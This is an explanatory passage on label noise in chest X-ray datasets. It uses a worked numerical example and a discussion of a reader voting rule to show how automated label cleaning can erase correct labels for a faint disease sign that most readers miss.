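A shared error is harder to fix, because the model learns it and then agrees with the wrong labels. A network trained on ChestX-ray14's emphysema labels, most of which marked air under the skin, would have little reason to flag them. Cleaning can even make such an error worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, readers recognized a faint sign of disease only 30% of the time on 50 of them and made random errors on the rest. If a program changes every label that the model in that example disagrees with, the results are:

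| | 950 ordinary X-rays | 50 with the faint sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels before cleaning | 808 | 15 |
| Labels flagged | 142 | 15 |
| Flagged labels that were truly wrong | 142 | 0 |
| Correct labels after cleaning | 950 | 0 |

Cleaning raises the share of correct labels from 82% to 95%, and about nine in ten flags are right. But cleaning also erases every correct label for the faint sign. A model trained on the cleaned labels would have no examples of the sign to learn from, and lowering the model's threshold would no longer help.

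Sending the flagged images to equally skilled readers would save only some of those labels. Under the voting rule of Bernhardt and colleagues, a correct label is kept if either of the next two readers recognizes the sign. The chance of that is 51%, so about 8 of the 15 correct labels would remain. No one would review the 35 wrong ones. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors may go undetected. They say their procedure does not overturn correct labels, but they assume that most readers would give the right answer. They made the same assumption in their chest X-ray simulation, where the simulated readers were right about two-thirds of the time even on ambiguous images.

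To find errors like these, a developer also has to check some labels the model agrees with against a source that can show what the readers missed, such as a CT scan or a biopsy.
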